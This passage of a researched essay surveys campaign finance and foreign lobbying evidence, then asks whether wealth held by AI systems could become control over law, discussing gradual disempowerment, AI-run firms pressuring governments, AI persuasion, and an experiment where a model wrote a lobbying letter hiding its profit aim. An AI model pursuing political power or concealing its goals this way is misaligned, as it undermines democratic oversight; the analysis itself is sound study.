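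Smith, whose group helped bring *SpeechNow*, told Osmonbekov that states cannot make corporations give up constitutional rights in return for the benefits of incorporation. If they could, a state might let newspapers incorporate only if they never criticised the governor. The initiative exempts news, which avoids that result, but Moore's theory does not obviously require the exemption.

Earlier cases favour Smith. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted corporate spending on ballot measures. Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent, much as Moore does now, that a corporation has only the powers its state gives it. In 2012 the Court struck down Montana's own 1912 ban on corporate election spending, which voters had passed in anger at the state's copper companies, because it conflicted with *Citizens United*. That ban was an ordinary prohibition, so Moore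 can say that the Court has not considered his version. The initiative looks especially weak where it applies to companies incorporated in other states, since those states normally define the companies' powers, and where it applies to federal elections, since federal law normally overrides state rules on their financing.

Several conservative nonprofits and the Montana Republican Party sued to overturn the initiative at 11.15 on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the vote, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). They claim that the initiative violates freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and that its terms are too vague to follow. The party, which is not itself a corporation, says it was harmed because it relies on corporate gifts to pay for independent spending on its candidates.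 The case has gone to William Mercer, a judge appointed by Trump, according to Winger's *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending* (2026).

Even if the initiative survives, the richest donors will lose little. Moore admits that it won't stop Elon Musk from "writing a big fat check" in Montana. It should stop him and other donors from using nonprofits to hide their donations, which may be its most useful effect. It would also make individual billionaires more important relative to companies, which already supply only a small share of election money.

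### The money on each side

Reformers needed little money to win in Montana. Jeff Mangan, who used to enforce the state's campaign finance rules, started the campaign through a volunteer-run nonprofit. The campaign collected at least 20,000 more signatures than the law required, according to Furshong (2026), in *Montanans push back against corporate money*. Mangan's group is in the same tax category as many dark money groups, so under its own ballot initiative it would have to register as a political committee before campaigning for another initiative.

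Opponents mostly wrote newspaper articles. They probably saw little point in buying advertisements against a popular measure when they could challenge it in court. A lawsuit has to persuade one judge and then the appeal judges, rather than hundreds of thousands of voters. Hawaii's legislature passed a law like Montana's in May 2026, and the US Chamber of Commerce has also sued over it.

Going through the courts also produces more durable results. *Citizens United* ended restrictions in Montana and 23 other states at once, according to Furshong. Reformers have to win one state at a time, and the same courts can strike down each victory. To reverse the ruling directly, they would need the Supreme Court to change its mind or a constitutional amendment, which requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the agreement of 38 states. By comparison, one statewide vote could undo Proposition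 42.

Wealthy donors therefore benefit from rules that most voters seem to dislike and cannot easily change. They got these rules largely because presidents appointed justices who already considered political spending speech. Money has not been enough to change the rules when the justices disagreed with donors. For example, the federal limits on gifts to candidates still stand, although donors have had half a century and plenty of resources to get rid of them.

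## How institutions change what money buys

Lawsuits and ballot measures on campaign finance matter only if the rules affect what money can buy. The rules may not affect this, because donors who are blocked from one way of spending can use another. The legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan compared political money to water, which "has to go somewhere".

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish formal power, such as the right to vote, from informal power, which comes from money, organisation or force. They argue that democracy gives citizens more formal power but also gives elites more reason to invest in informal power. Elites are less prone to free-riding than ordinary citizens because they are few and each has a lot at stake. After the abolition of slavery, for example, landowners in the American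 South kept a low-wage plantation economy, partly by using violence and stopping Black citizens from voting.

In the simplest version of the model, elites can cancel out a reform completely. Suppose an elite has 30 units of power and the citizens have 20. The elite stopped at 30 because another unit would have cost more than it was worth. A reform then gives the citizens 15 more units. The prize and the price per unit haven't changed, so the elite's best choice is still to be 10 units ahead, and it buys 15 more. The elite then gets its way as often as before, but spends more to do so.

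The offset is smaller if the reform makes extra power more expensive. If a ban leaves only channels that cost twice as much, the elite will settle for a smaller lead. So the effect of a reform depends largely on how cheaply the elite can buy power through the remaining channels.

### American states after *Citizens United*

*Citizens United* forced nearly half of the states to drop restrictions on independent spending by companies and unions. The other states had no such restrictions, so researchers can compare how the two groups changed after 2010.

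*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams 2016) found that the *Citizens United* ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house race by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. A 2012 draft covering 31,080 races from 2000 to 2010 found no change in the number of candidates or in direct donations, which points to independent spending as the cause. In North Carolina, outside groups spent $2.6 million on the 2010 state elections, nearly 92% of it to help Republicans. Groups connected to one businessman, Art Pope, accounted for 72% of the total. Republicans won 20 of the 27 races those groups targeted.

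*After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) also found Republican gains, along with more conservative legislatures. An earlier version, which the three described in *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (The Monkey Cage, 2017), put the average gain at 5% of seats. The gain was as much as 12% where unions were weak and corporations strong, but there was no discernible effect where unions were strong. The same rule change thus seems to have mattered most where business had no well-funded opponent.

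These effects are surprisingly large, given that Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns persuade so few voters. Spending may have more effect in state legislative races, where voters know little about the candidates. But Republicans also did very well across the country in 2010, and some of the states that swung hardest, such as Wisconsin and Michigan, happened to have bans before the ruling. If those states would have swung anyway, the comparison overstates the ruling's effect.

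Policy changes help separate these explanations. Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, compared each affected state with a weighted mix of unaffected states whose policies had followed the same path before the ruling. From 2010 to 2016, top corporate tax rates in the affected states averaged about 4% lower than in the comparison mix, which would turn a 7% rate into roughly 6.7%. The reduction was about 8% in states that had restricted only corporations. The affected states also made it harder to win large damages from companies in court, but their abortion and gun laws showed no clear change. A general swing to the Republicans should have moved those laws too, so the pattern suggests that corporate money had some effect of its own.

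However, Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, found no statistically significant effect on tax rates, tax breaks or revenue in ten years of data after the ruling. They could not rule out a moderate effect, so a 4% reduction may be compatible with their results. In a Cato Institute brief, they suggest that the old bans may never have limited corporate influence. That would fit Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, since companies could already lobby and their executives could donate.

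The Roosevelt Institute's *Citizens United 15 Years Later* reports that over 80% of billionaires' 2024 election spending went through channels that were illegal before the ruling. That figure overstates how much spending the ruling added, because billionaires have been free to buy their own advertisements since 1976 and would probably have spent some of the money that way anyway.

### Limits on campaign money

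Stricter rules can change who runs for office. Brazil introduced spending caps for mayoral elections, using a formula that gave similar municipalities different caps. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, found that stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. Incumbents were also less likely to win re-election. But the researchers found no significant short-run improvement in policy outcomes such as health and education.

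Colombia provides better evidence on what donors get. In its 2011 mayoral elections, the limit on a campaign's total contributions was 58 million pesos (about $17,000) in municipalities with fewer than 25,000 registered voters and 110 million (about $32,000) in larger ones. *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz, 2020) compares towns just below and just above that threshold, which should otherwise be similar.

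Under the looser limit, each of the winning mayor's donors received about 3.4 more municipal contracts. The plausible range is 0.7 to 6, and even the low end is large compared with the roughly 0.3 contracts that the average donor in the sample received. Donors' contracts were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to run over budget, nearly double the rate under the tighter limit.

The higher limit seems to have worked by making mayors more dependent on a few donors. Each of a campaign's two largest donors supplied 13 percentage points more of its revenue, while the other donors gave no more than before. The researchers found no sign that elections became less competitive or that winners had worse disciplinary records. Donors in the stricter towns could have hidden their gifts, which would exaggerate the effect, but the researchers checked for this and found no evidence of it.

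A spending cap can also make each euro or dollar spent under it more valuable. Bekkouche and Cagé (2018), in *The Price of a Vote*, estimated that a vote cost about €6 in French legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite estimates that an extra $100,000 gains a US House candidate at most one percentage point of the vote, which implies a price of at least $50 a vote in a race with 200,000 voters. The comparison is rough because the methods and periods differ, but the gap would make sense if French candidates, who face spending caps, are still introducing themselves to voters when they reach the limit. At €6 a vote, a €10,000 advantage would bring in nearly 1,700 votes, so a cap would have to be strict to keep money from deciding close races.

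Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020) found in *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* that campaign spending raised candidates' vote shares in both France and Britain, but much less for candidates from radical and extreme parties. They attribute part of the difference to the stigma of voting for such parties, which advertising apparently can't easily remove.

### Two bans on corporate donations

Lithuania and Brazil both banned corporate donations, with different results. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2017) covers 250,000 Lithuanian government contracts from 2008 to 2013. Before the ban took effect in 2012, companies that had donated to parties won tenders more often than similar companies that had not. Afterward, the donors' chance of winning fell by five percentage points relative to other companies, and their advantage disappeared.

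Most of these tenders were sealed-bid auctions that the lowest bidder won, which should have left little room for favours. Baltrunaite thinks officials leaked information about rivals' bids. A company that would have bid €80,000 could charge €99,000 and still win if it knew that the next-lowest bid was €100,000. Two findings support this explanation: the ban affected only auctions with several bidders, and donors won by narrow margins more often before it than after.

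She estimates that past donors won 29% of contracts and cut their prices by 24% after the ban. Public procurement was about 14% of Lithuania's economy, so the favours had cost the country 0.14 × 0.29 × 0.24, or almost 1% of GDP. The 24% is the least certain of these numbers, because companies may also have supplied lower-quality goods. But price growth also slowed for medicines and medical equipment, whose quality is more standardised.

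Brazil's ban followed a Supreme Court ruling in 2015. Cavgias and Granella (2021), in *Campaign money for nothing?*, a preliminary paper, found that it removed only part of donor companies' advantage:

| | Lithuania | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on gifts from individuals | Halved to about €6,400 | 10% of the donor's income |
| Donor companies' advantage before the ban | About 5 percentage points in the chance of winning a tender | 20 to 25% more federal tenders won |
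| Change after the ban | Advantage disappeared | Advantage fell by 2 to 11 percentage points |
| Gifts from individuals | No sign that they replaced corporate money | Large gifts from companies' owners and board members became over 50% more common |

Brazilian companies did roughly what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts, though they only partly offset the ban. The limit on personal donations did little to stop them, because an owner who earned 10 million reais could still give a million. Lithuania closed that route and also introduced state funding, which made up 66% of the main parties' income in 2012, so its parties had less need to find new ways to take business money. Because Lithuania made these changes at once, nobody can tell how much the corporate ban would have achieved alone.

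### Contracts, jobs and connections

In *The Spoils of Victory*, Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson (2014) studied Brazilian elections held before the country banned corporate donations. They compared companies that had backed narrow winners and narrow losers in races for the national legislature. When a candidate from the ruling Workers' Party won, public-works companies that had donated to the candidate received extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donation.

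If a company donated 100,000 reais and made a 10% profit on its contracts, a win would bring in 140,000. With an even chance of winning, the donation would lose money on average unless the profit margin exceeded about 14%. Public-works companies may well have had higher margins, especially if officials let them overcharge.

Even so, the link between money and reward is much clearer here than in studies of the US Congress, partly because fewer people have to agree. An American company that wants a tax credit needs majorities in both chambers, but a Colombian mayor can direct a small contract almost alone. The law requires the town to advertise such contracts for only one day. In the town of Amalfi, a donor who gave the mayor's campaign $3,000 later signed 86 municipal contracts worth more than $500,000, only five of them through competitive tender.

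Donors may also gain lasting access to the contracting system. Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño (2025), in *Pay-to-Play*, found that people and companies that donated in Colombia's 2015 mayoral elections received about 16% more in contract value than non-donors during the next mayoral term. The advantage was still about 14% in the following term, although mayors cannot serve two terms in a row. Some donors may have kept their advantage because their first contracts gave them the chance to learn how to win more.

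Some companies have a politician as an owner or director and may not need to donate. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Raymond Fisman studied how Indonesian share prices moved in the 1990s when rumours spread that President Suharto was ill. Companies close to Suharto lost more value than others, and Fisman estimated that connections might account for as much as a quarter of a company's worth. He and several colleagues later applied a similar method to companies with ties to the American vice-president Dick Cheney, who had heart trouble, and found that the ties were worth nothing. Suharto could grant a monopoly by decree, which no American official can do. But Cheney was not the president, so the comparison makes American institutions look a little better than they are.

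Mara Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) covered 47 countries. Politically connected companies made up about 8% of the world's stock market value. They were more common in countries with more corruption and less common in countries with more limits on officials' behaviour. The countries also differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the limits themselves reduced connections.

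Political connections can be valuable to companies even in a country with strong institutions. *Do Politicians Affect Firm Outcomes?* (Diegmann, Pohlan and Weber, 2024) found that German companies with links to members of the federal parliament were less likely to close and hired more people, but did not become more productive. Their credit ratings improved, while subsidies and public contracts explained little of the effect. Lenders may have expected the state to help a connected company in trouble, in which case the company could have benefited without the politician doing anything.

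### Which institutions matter most

Spending caps seem to matter most for donors who want to change who holds office, because a rich donor can't easily get around a limit on the whole campaign. American courts have ruled out such caps, so in the United States the main check is an opponent with enough money to respond. For donors who want contracts, rules that limit officials' discretion probably matter more. Lithuania awarded contracts through strict auctions, but donors still had an advantage until the country also banned their donations.

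Enforcement may matter as much as the rules. Colombian law bars donors who gave more than 2% of a campaign's spending limit from receiving contracts from that municipality, but mayors often ignore it. In 2024, Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño ran an experiment in 876 municipalities, in which some new mayors received letters about these rules. Some letters said that journalists would be watching donors' contracts, and others named the Inspector General, who can prosecute. Some also included a list of local donors.

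Only the letter that named the Inspector General and included a donor list had a clear effect. It lowered a donor's chance of getting a contract in a given month by 0.8 percentage points and the value of donors' contracts by about 5%. The effect lasted until the study ended, up to nine months later. Disclosure alone therefore seems weak. Colombia already published both donations and contracts, but mayors changed their behaviour only when someone with the power to punish them had evidence. However, the difference between this letter's effect and that of a letter with a donor list but no mention of the Inspector General could be due to chance.

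An independent civil service should help for the same reason, since an official who does not owe their job to the mayor can more easily refuse a favour. In Brazil, politicians give out many public jobs. The American Economic Association's *The spoils system in Brazil* (2020) describes research that followed about two million supporters of local parties, including donors, from 1997 to 2014. The research found that public jobs often went to the best-connected applicants, who were often the least capable.

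The effect of strong parties is less clear. Only a quarter of Colombians identified with a party in 2011, so candidates could not rely on a party label to win votes and needed private donors more. But a strong party can organise the exchange of money for favours. In Brazil, Boas and colleagues found extra contracts for donors to the Workers' Party but not for donors to its allies. In the Czech Republic, the value of companies' contracts rose when the party they had funded gained power in a region and fell when it lost power, according to *Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts* (2019).

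Independent courts can tighten or loosen campaign finance rules. Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations while Congress was trying to keep them legal, whereas the US Supreme Court struck down limits that Congress had passed. Courts more reliably reduce what money buys when they punish individual deals. A Colombian court sentenced Samuel Moreno, a former mayor of Bogotá, to 18 years in prison for taking money from a city contractor.

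## Foreign lobbying as a model of wealth without a vote

When Lithuania banned corporate donations, the companies' owners could still vote, stand for office and give smaller sums in their own names. Foreign governments, foreign companies and foreign citizens living abroad can do none of these things in the United States. Their wealth is politically excluded, which makes it the closest existing parallel to wealth that AI systems might own. But they may lobby, so their experience gives some idea of what political influence money can buy without votes or donations.

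### What the law forbids and allows

US law closes elections to foreign money but leaves most other channels open:

| Channel | American-owned company | Foreign company or government |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to federal candidates | Only through a PAC | None |
| Independent expenditures and super PACs | Unlimited | None |
| Ballot measures | Unlimited | Legal under federal law, but 24 states ban it |
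| Advertising about issues | Unlimited | Unlimited, if it does not promote a candidate |
| Lobbying | Unlimited, with quarterly reports | Unlimited, often with more detailed reports |

The election ban also bars foreigners from taking part in other people's decisions about election spending, according to the FEC's *Foreign nationals*. A French executive at an American company, for example, may not help choose which candidates its PAC supports. The ban does not apply to permanent residents (green card holders).

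Benjamin Bluman and Asenath Steiman, two foreigners who lived and worked legally in the United States, sued in 2010 for the right to give to candidates. In *Bluman v. FEC*, a three-judge court ruled against them, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in January 2012. According to the FEC, the lower court relied on earlier cases that let governments keep foreigners off juries and out of police jobs. It concluded that foreigners have no constitutional right to take part in "activities of democratic self-government". Brett Kavanaugh wrote the lower court's opinion, and later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion against the party spending caps.

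The government had to prove only that the plaintiffs did not belong to the political community, not that their money would corrupt anyone. *Contextualizing Corruption*, a law review article, calls the ruling's foundations shaky. One difficulty is that *Citizens United*, decided the year before, had held that the government could not restrict political speech just because the speaker was a corporation.

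*Bluman* left foreigners free to campaign on issues, and the FEC treats ballot measures as issues. In 2018 the Australian mining company Sandfire and its subsidiary gave $287,857 to two committees that opposed a Montana initiative for stricter mining permits. Voters rejected the initiative. The FEC later voted 4 to 2 to dismiss a complaint about the donations, according to MultiState (2021).

States have been closing this gap quickly. Nine passed bans in 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Laws governing foreign spending in ballot measure campaigns*), and Alabama followed in March 2026. Of the 24 states with bans, 17 also ban indirect gifts (Ballotpedia, *Nebraska becomes second state to enact or expand a foreign funding ban*, 2026). Ohio made such gifts a crime, and a divided appeals court let the state enforce its law during a legal challenge (Bloomberg Government, *Ohio Can Bar Foreign Nationals’ Campaign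 Giving*, 2025).

In 2021 Hydro-Québec, a power company owned by Quebec's government, spent more than $20 million defending a planned power line through Maine, but 59% of voters blocked it. Two years later, 86% of Maine voters approved a ban on election spending by any company in which foreign governments own 5% or more. The ban could stop an American company from spending on elections even if all its other shareholders were American. A federal appeals court rejected the 5% threshold, according to Steptoe's *Steps to Take as States Expand Foreign Influence Bans*. In autumn 2026 a district judge permanently blocked important parts of the law, according to Erikson's *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine’s Decision* (2026).

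The law allows foreign lobbying but requires disclosure. Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to counter Nazi propaganda. It requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or individual to register with the Justice Department and report what they do. Lobbyists for private foreign companies can often use the less demanding domestic register.

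The government has sent mixed signals about enforcing FARA:

- **February 2025.** The attorney general limited criminal charges to cases of traditional espionage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach*.
- **September 2025.** A presidential memorandum made enforcement a priority again for nonprofits and for Americans with close foreign ties, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update*.
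- **August 2026.** The Justice Department said it planned to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms use, but gave no date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).
- **September 2026.** The department warned unregistered agents that they still risked penalties, after a year with few cases, according to *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*.

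The duty to register has barely changed, but ignoring it has probably become less risky. Some states have responded with their own disclosure laws, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New Year and a Renewed Focus on Foreign Influence Laws*.

### What foreign lobbying has bought

Much of the evidence concerns trade, where foreign exporters' goals are easy to identify. In *Foreign Lobbies and U.S. Trade Policy* (2006), Kishore Gawande, Pravin Krishna and Michael Robbins compared American industries and found lower tariffs and other import barriers where foreign interests lobbied more. The pattern held after they adjusted for many other influences on trade policy. Exporters may have lobbied where they expected to succeed, which would exaggerate the effect. But if they lobbied hardest where barriers were highest, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

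*Market Access for Sale* (Kee, Olarreaga and Silva, 2004) estimates that Latin American and Caribbean exporters earned a return of about 50%, or $1.50 for each dollar spent, by lobbying for US tariff preferences (lower tariffs than other countries paid). Kang's estimate for American energy groups was $2.40 to $2.50 per dollar, so foreign lobbying may pay less, but the two figures come from different models and policies. Kee and colleagues attribute the return to the low weight that the US government seemed to give to general welfare when it granted the preferences.

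*The Role of Importers and Exporters*, a study of US tariff preferences for Latin American goods, found that lobbying by both foreign exporters and American importers mattered. An importer of Colombian flowers also gains from a lower tariff on them, and its American owners can vote and donate.

Caribbean governments have also lobbied in Washington on tourism. Gawande, Maloney and Montes-Rojas (2009), in *Foreign informational lobbying can enhance tourism*, followed several countries over time and found a strong association between lobbying and the number of American visitors. This is weaker evidence of political influence, because a government that is building hotels has reason to lobby and advertise at the same time, and visitors may come because of the hotels or the advertisements.

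Lobbying may also improve foreign governments' reputations. In *Nudging the Needle* (2019), Jon Pevehouse and Felicity Vabulas compared the State Department's annual human rights reports with Amnesty International's reports on the same countries. Governments that lobbied more received more favorable State Department reports relative to Amnesty's. A more favorable report has some value to a government that wants American aid or weapons, but it is a much smaller gain than a change in law.

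FARA filings help researchers study access because they list individual meetings, which domestic lobbying reports do not. Recent work by Grotteria and co-authors links each meeting with a legislator to a single foreign client. *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers* (2023), by Hye Young You and three colleagues, uses FARA reports to test a model in which politicians trust lobbyists who turn unsuitable clients away, and clients pay to benefit from that trust. The data fitted one of the model's predictions, that lobbyists are more selective about the clients they bring to politicians who share their ideology.

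If the model is right, money alone does not guarantee a foreign government an introduction from the lobbyists a senator trusts most. Those lobbyists have the most to lose by bringing her a client she would regret meeting, so such a client would have to pay more or settle for a lobbyist with less credibility.

### American partners

Foreign owners can get around some of their exclusion by working through Americans, most simply by owning an American company. The US subsidiary of a foreign corporation may run a PAC if the parent does not fund its election spending and only US citizens or permanent residents make the PAC's decisions. The subsidiary's employees can also vote, so a foreign carmaker that builds a factory in Alabama gains thousands of workers whose jobs matter to the state's senators, much as Walmart's workers matter to politicians in Arkansas.

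Companies have broken these rules. American Pacific International Capital, a Chinese-owned company in California, gave $1.3 million to a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush's 2016 presidential campaign. The FEC fined the company $550,000 because foreigners had taken part in the decision to give, and fined the super PAC $390,000. The company's fine was 42 cents per dollar given. If the FEC caught one such gift in four, the expected fine would be about 11 cents per dollar. Fines alone would then be a weak deterrent, although individuals who knowingly break the ban can also go to prison for up to five years.

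Foreign money can also enter politics through nonprofits. 101.1 FM The Answer's *States are increasingly taking election integrity measures* describes a critical report which says that the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal group, has raised nearly $280 million from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and spent $130 million on ballot measures in 26 states. The fund has other donors, so the totals don't show how much of Wyss's money reached those campaigns. Nebraska sued Wyss and six groups in November 2025 under its ban on foreign contributions. Since April 2026 the state has also required donors to ballot campaigns to declare that they have not accepted more than $100,000 from foreigners in the previous four years.

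Think tanks offer foreign governments expertise and an appearance of independence. Such governments gave more than $110 million to 50 leading American think tanks over five years, according to Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout's *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025). Much of this money probably paid for ordinary research. But in 2014 The New York Times reported that Norway had agreed to give a Washington research centre $5 million to press American officials to double spending on a foreign aid programme.

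Foreign governments also hire former officials, although the law restricts this work more than work for domestic clients. A former member of Congress may advise an American company on lobbying immediately after leaving office, but has to wait a year before helping a foreign government influence US officials.

Years after David Rivera, a Republican from Miami, left Congress, he and the political consultant Esther Nuhfer won a $50 million contract from PDV USA, which the Miami Herald describes as the US subsidiary of Venezuela's national oil company. Venezuela's government wanted the first Trump administration to normalise relations. Rivera lobbied Marco Rubio, a longtime friend who was then a senator, and Representative Pete Sessions. He and Nuhfer also arranged meetings between American policymakers and senior Venezuelan officials, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Congressman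 and Lobbyist Convicted of Acting as Unregistered Agents*.

They could have lobbied for Venezuela legally if they had registered under FARA. Prosecutors argued that the defendants didn't disclose the work because doing so would have ruined Rivera's reputation as an anti-communist. That reputation was probably also a large part of why Venezuela valued him. About $600,000 of the proceeds went into Rivera's campaign for state office in Florida, so money from a foreign government's company reached an American election despite the ban.

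A jury convicted Rivera and Nuhfer in May 2026 of FARA violations and money laundering offences. In October a judge sentenced Rivera to 10 years in prison and Nuhfer to five. Rivera plans to appeal and has applied for a presidential pardon, according to PBS News' *Former GOP Rep. David Rivera sentenced to 10 years for secret Venezuela lobbying* (2026).

Venezuela seems to have got very little for its money. In January 2019 the Trump administration recognised an opposition leader as the country's president and imposed sanctions on the state oil company. But successful secret deals are less likely to end in court, so one exposed failure is weak evidence of how such deals usually turn out.

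### Covert campaigns online

A foreign government can also bypass officials and try to influence voters in secret. *Foreign Influence and Domestic Policy* (2021), a research review by Toke Aidt, Facundo Albornoz and Esther Hauk, distinguishes attempts to obtain a particular policy from attempts to influence a country's political institutions. Lobbying for a lower tariff is the first kind, and interfering in an election is closer to the second.

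The best-known covert campaign is Russia's use of fake American accounts on social media before the 2016 presidential election. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) measured its effect on Twitter users by surveying nearly 1,500 Americans several times during the election campaign and matching their answers to the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent could have seen about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

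Even that average is misleading, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. If the same share held in the last month of the campaign, everyone else averaged about one Russian post a day. The users who saw the most were strong Republicans, most of whom were already likely to vote for Trump. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's opinions or votes.

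The study does not rule out that Russia affected the result. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election, and a survey of 1,500 people could not detect a shift that small. The study also left out other platforms and the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, which American journalists covered for weeks.

AI has made fake posts and articles cheaper to produce, but not necessarily more persuasive. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported banning accounts behind covert campaigns, including Russian and Iranian ones, and has said most of these campaigns attracted little genuine engagement. The company has a reason to play down misuse of its product, but its account fits what Eady and colleagues found on Twitter.

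### What exclusion makes expensive

Exclusion from elections mainly makes it harder for foreign interests to threaten politicians. If a foreign steelmaker and an American one disagree about a tariff, both can hire former officials and pay for research, but only the American company can fund a super PAC against a senator who votes the wrong way. A foreign government with ten times Fairshake's budget could not lawfully spend any of it to defeat Sherrod Brown.

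Being unable to vote or donate hinders a foreign client much less when it wants to get a meeting, offer a well-drafted amendment or help a legislator who already agrees. These tactics matter most on obscure questions, such as the tariff on one Caribbean product. They are also more useful when some Americans would share the gain, because those Americans can supply the votes and donations that the client cannot. But the client then depends on partners who have their own interests and may want something different next year.

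In a much more prominent fight, TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, lobbied heavily against a bill to make it sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The House passed the bill by 352 to 65 in March 2024, and it became law the following month. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in his first term, but he opposed the bill and, after he returned to office, repeatedly delayed enforcing the law.

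Republican megadonor Jeff Yass's firm was one of ByteDance's largest American investors. Trump said that he and Yass had not discussed TikTok, and the app's popularity with young voters gave Trump another reason to change his mind. But Yass, unlike ByteDance, could legally donate to American politicians.

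## Whether AI-held wealth would convert into control over law

ByteDance could at least own shares, sign contracts and hire lobbyists in its own name, but an AI system cannot, because current law generally treats it as a tool, product or service (*Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, 2026). For now, an AI system could control wealth only through a company that follows its decisions or people who hold the money and spend it as the system advises. The article warns that "the line between managing another's property and holding property of one's own" can quickly disappear.

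If AI systems came to control great wealth in one of these ways, they might lawfully obtain particular provisions, such as a tax exemption for data centres. They might gain broad control of legislation, so that most bills passed or failed as they wished. Or they might gain the power to redefine what is lawful, by changing who may own property, who may spend money on politics or what a constitution forbids. Success at one does not imply success at the others. The sugar industry, for example, kept its subsidy for many years without gaining any say over defence or abortion law.

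### Why conversion might be easy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power. Companies already turn wealth into policy through lobbying and donations, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and these channels work whether or not the resulting policy is good for people. If AI systems did most of the work, more of the economy's money would go to businesses they run, and more lobbying would serve those businesses.

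They also argue that governments have a reason to keep citizens satisfied because governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the civil service. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. If ten AI-run companies paid 70% of a government's taxes in equal shares, one company's threat to leave would put 7% of the government's tax revenue at risk. Few ministers could ignore such a threat, even if the company spent nothing on lobbying or elections.

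This is the most plausible route to broad control, but it depends on an economy that does not yet exist, and Norway has stayed democratic despite large oil revenues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. A political reaction could interrupt either process.

Particular provisions would be easier to get. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier expect AI to help lobbyists with "microlegislation", small changes to a bill that few people notice but that are worth a lot to one client. Their *How AI Could Write Our Laws* gives the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Microsoft's lobbyists had asked for the bill, which would have helped keep Google's software out of classrooms.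 In a passage that The Washington Times (2023) quotes, Sanders and Schneier argue that AI could find and compare such changes almost instantly, while a team of lobbyists can take days or weeks.

An early test of AI lobbying gave mixed results. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, asked an OpenAI model whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for always answering "no" and 52.2% for the previous model. The newer model also wrote to the sponsor of a drug-pricing bill on behalf of a drug company, but in its first letter it supported government price negotiations, which could hurt the company. Nay then told it to pursue higher profits without revealing that aim, and it wrote a letter asking negotiators to take research costs into account. Models have improved so much since then that the accuracy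 figures are out of date.

Cheap expertise matters because the returns to lobbying on any one policy fall quickly as spending rises. In the most favourable case in Kang's model of energy lobbying, spending $3 million on a policy has only ten times the effect of spending $1,000. A client that spread $9 million evenly across 9,000 policies could therefore expect 0.45 extra policies to pass, 300 times as many as if it spent $3 million on each of three policies.

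An AI system might do serious work on a bill for $1,000, which no human firm could. The gain would be smaller than that price suggests, because Kang found only 538 energy proposals in two years, and congressional staff could not handle thousands of requests from one client.

AI systems could also be more patient than most clients. If a provision has a 5% chance of passing in each two-year Congress, a client who keeps trying for 40 years has a 64% chance of getting it. But human organisations can be patient too. Republican committees lost their case against the party spending caps in 2001 and won a similar one in 2026.

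Coordination might be a larger advantage, because it could end free-riding. If copies of one AI system ran every company that would gain from a tax cut, and cared about their combined profits, they would lobby for the sake of the whole industry's gain instead of waiting for each other to act. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together. But each company's owners would want its AI to put that company first, and many industries already reduce free-riding through a trade association.

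### Persuading voters and officials

AI systems are already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more.

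The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. AI therefore seems to win by supplying more information faster. This advantage would help less in a senator's office, where a human lobbyist usually does the talking.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

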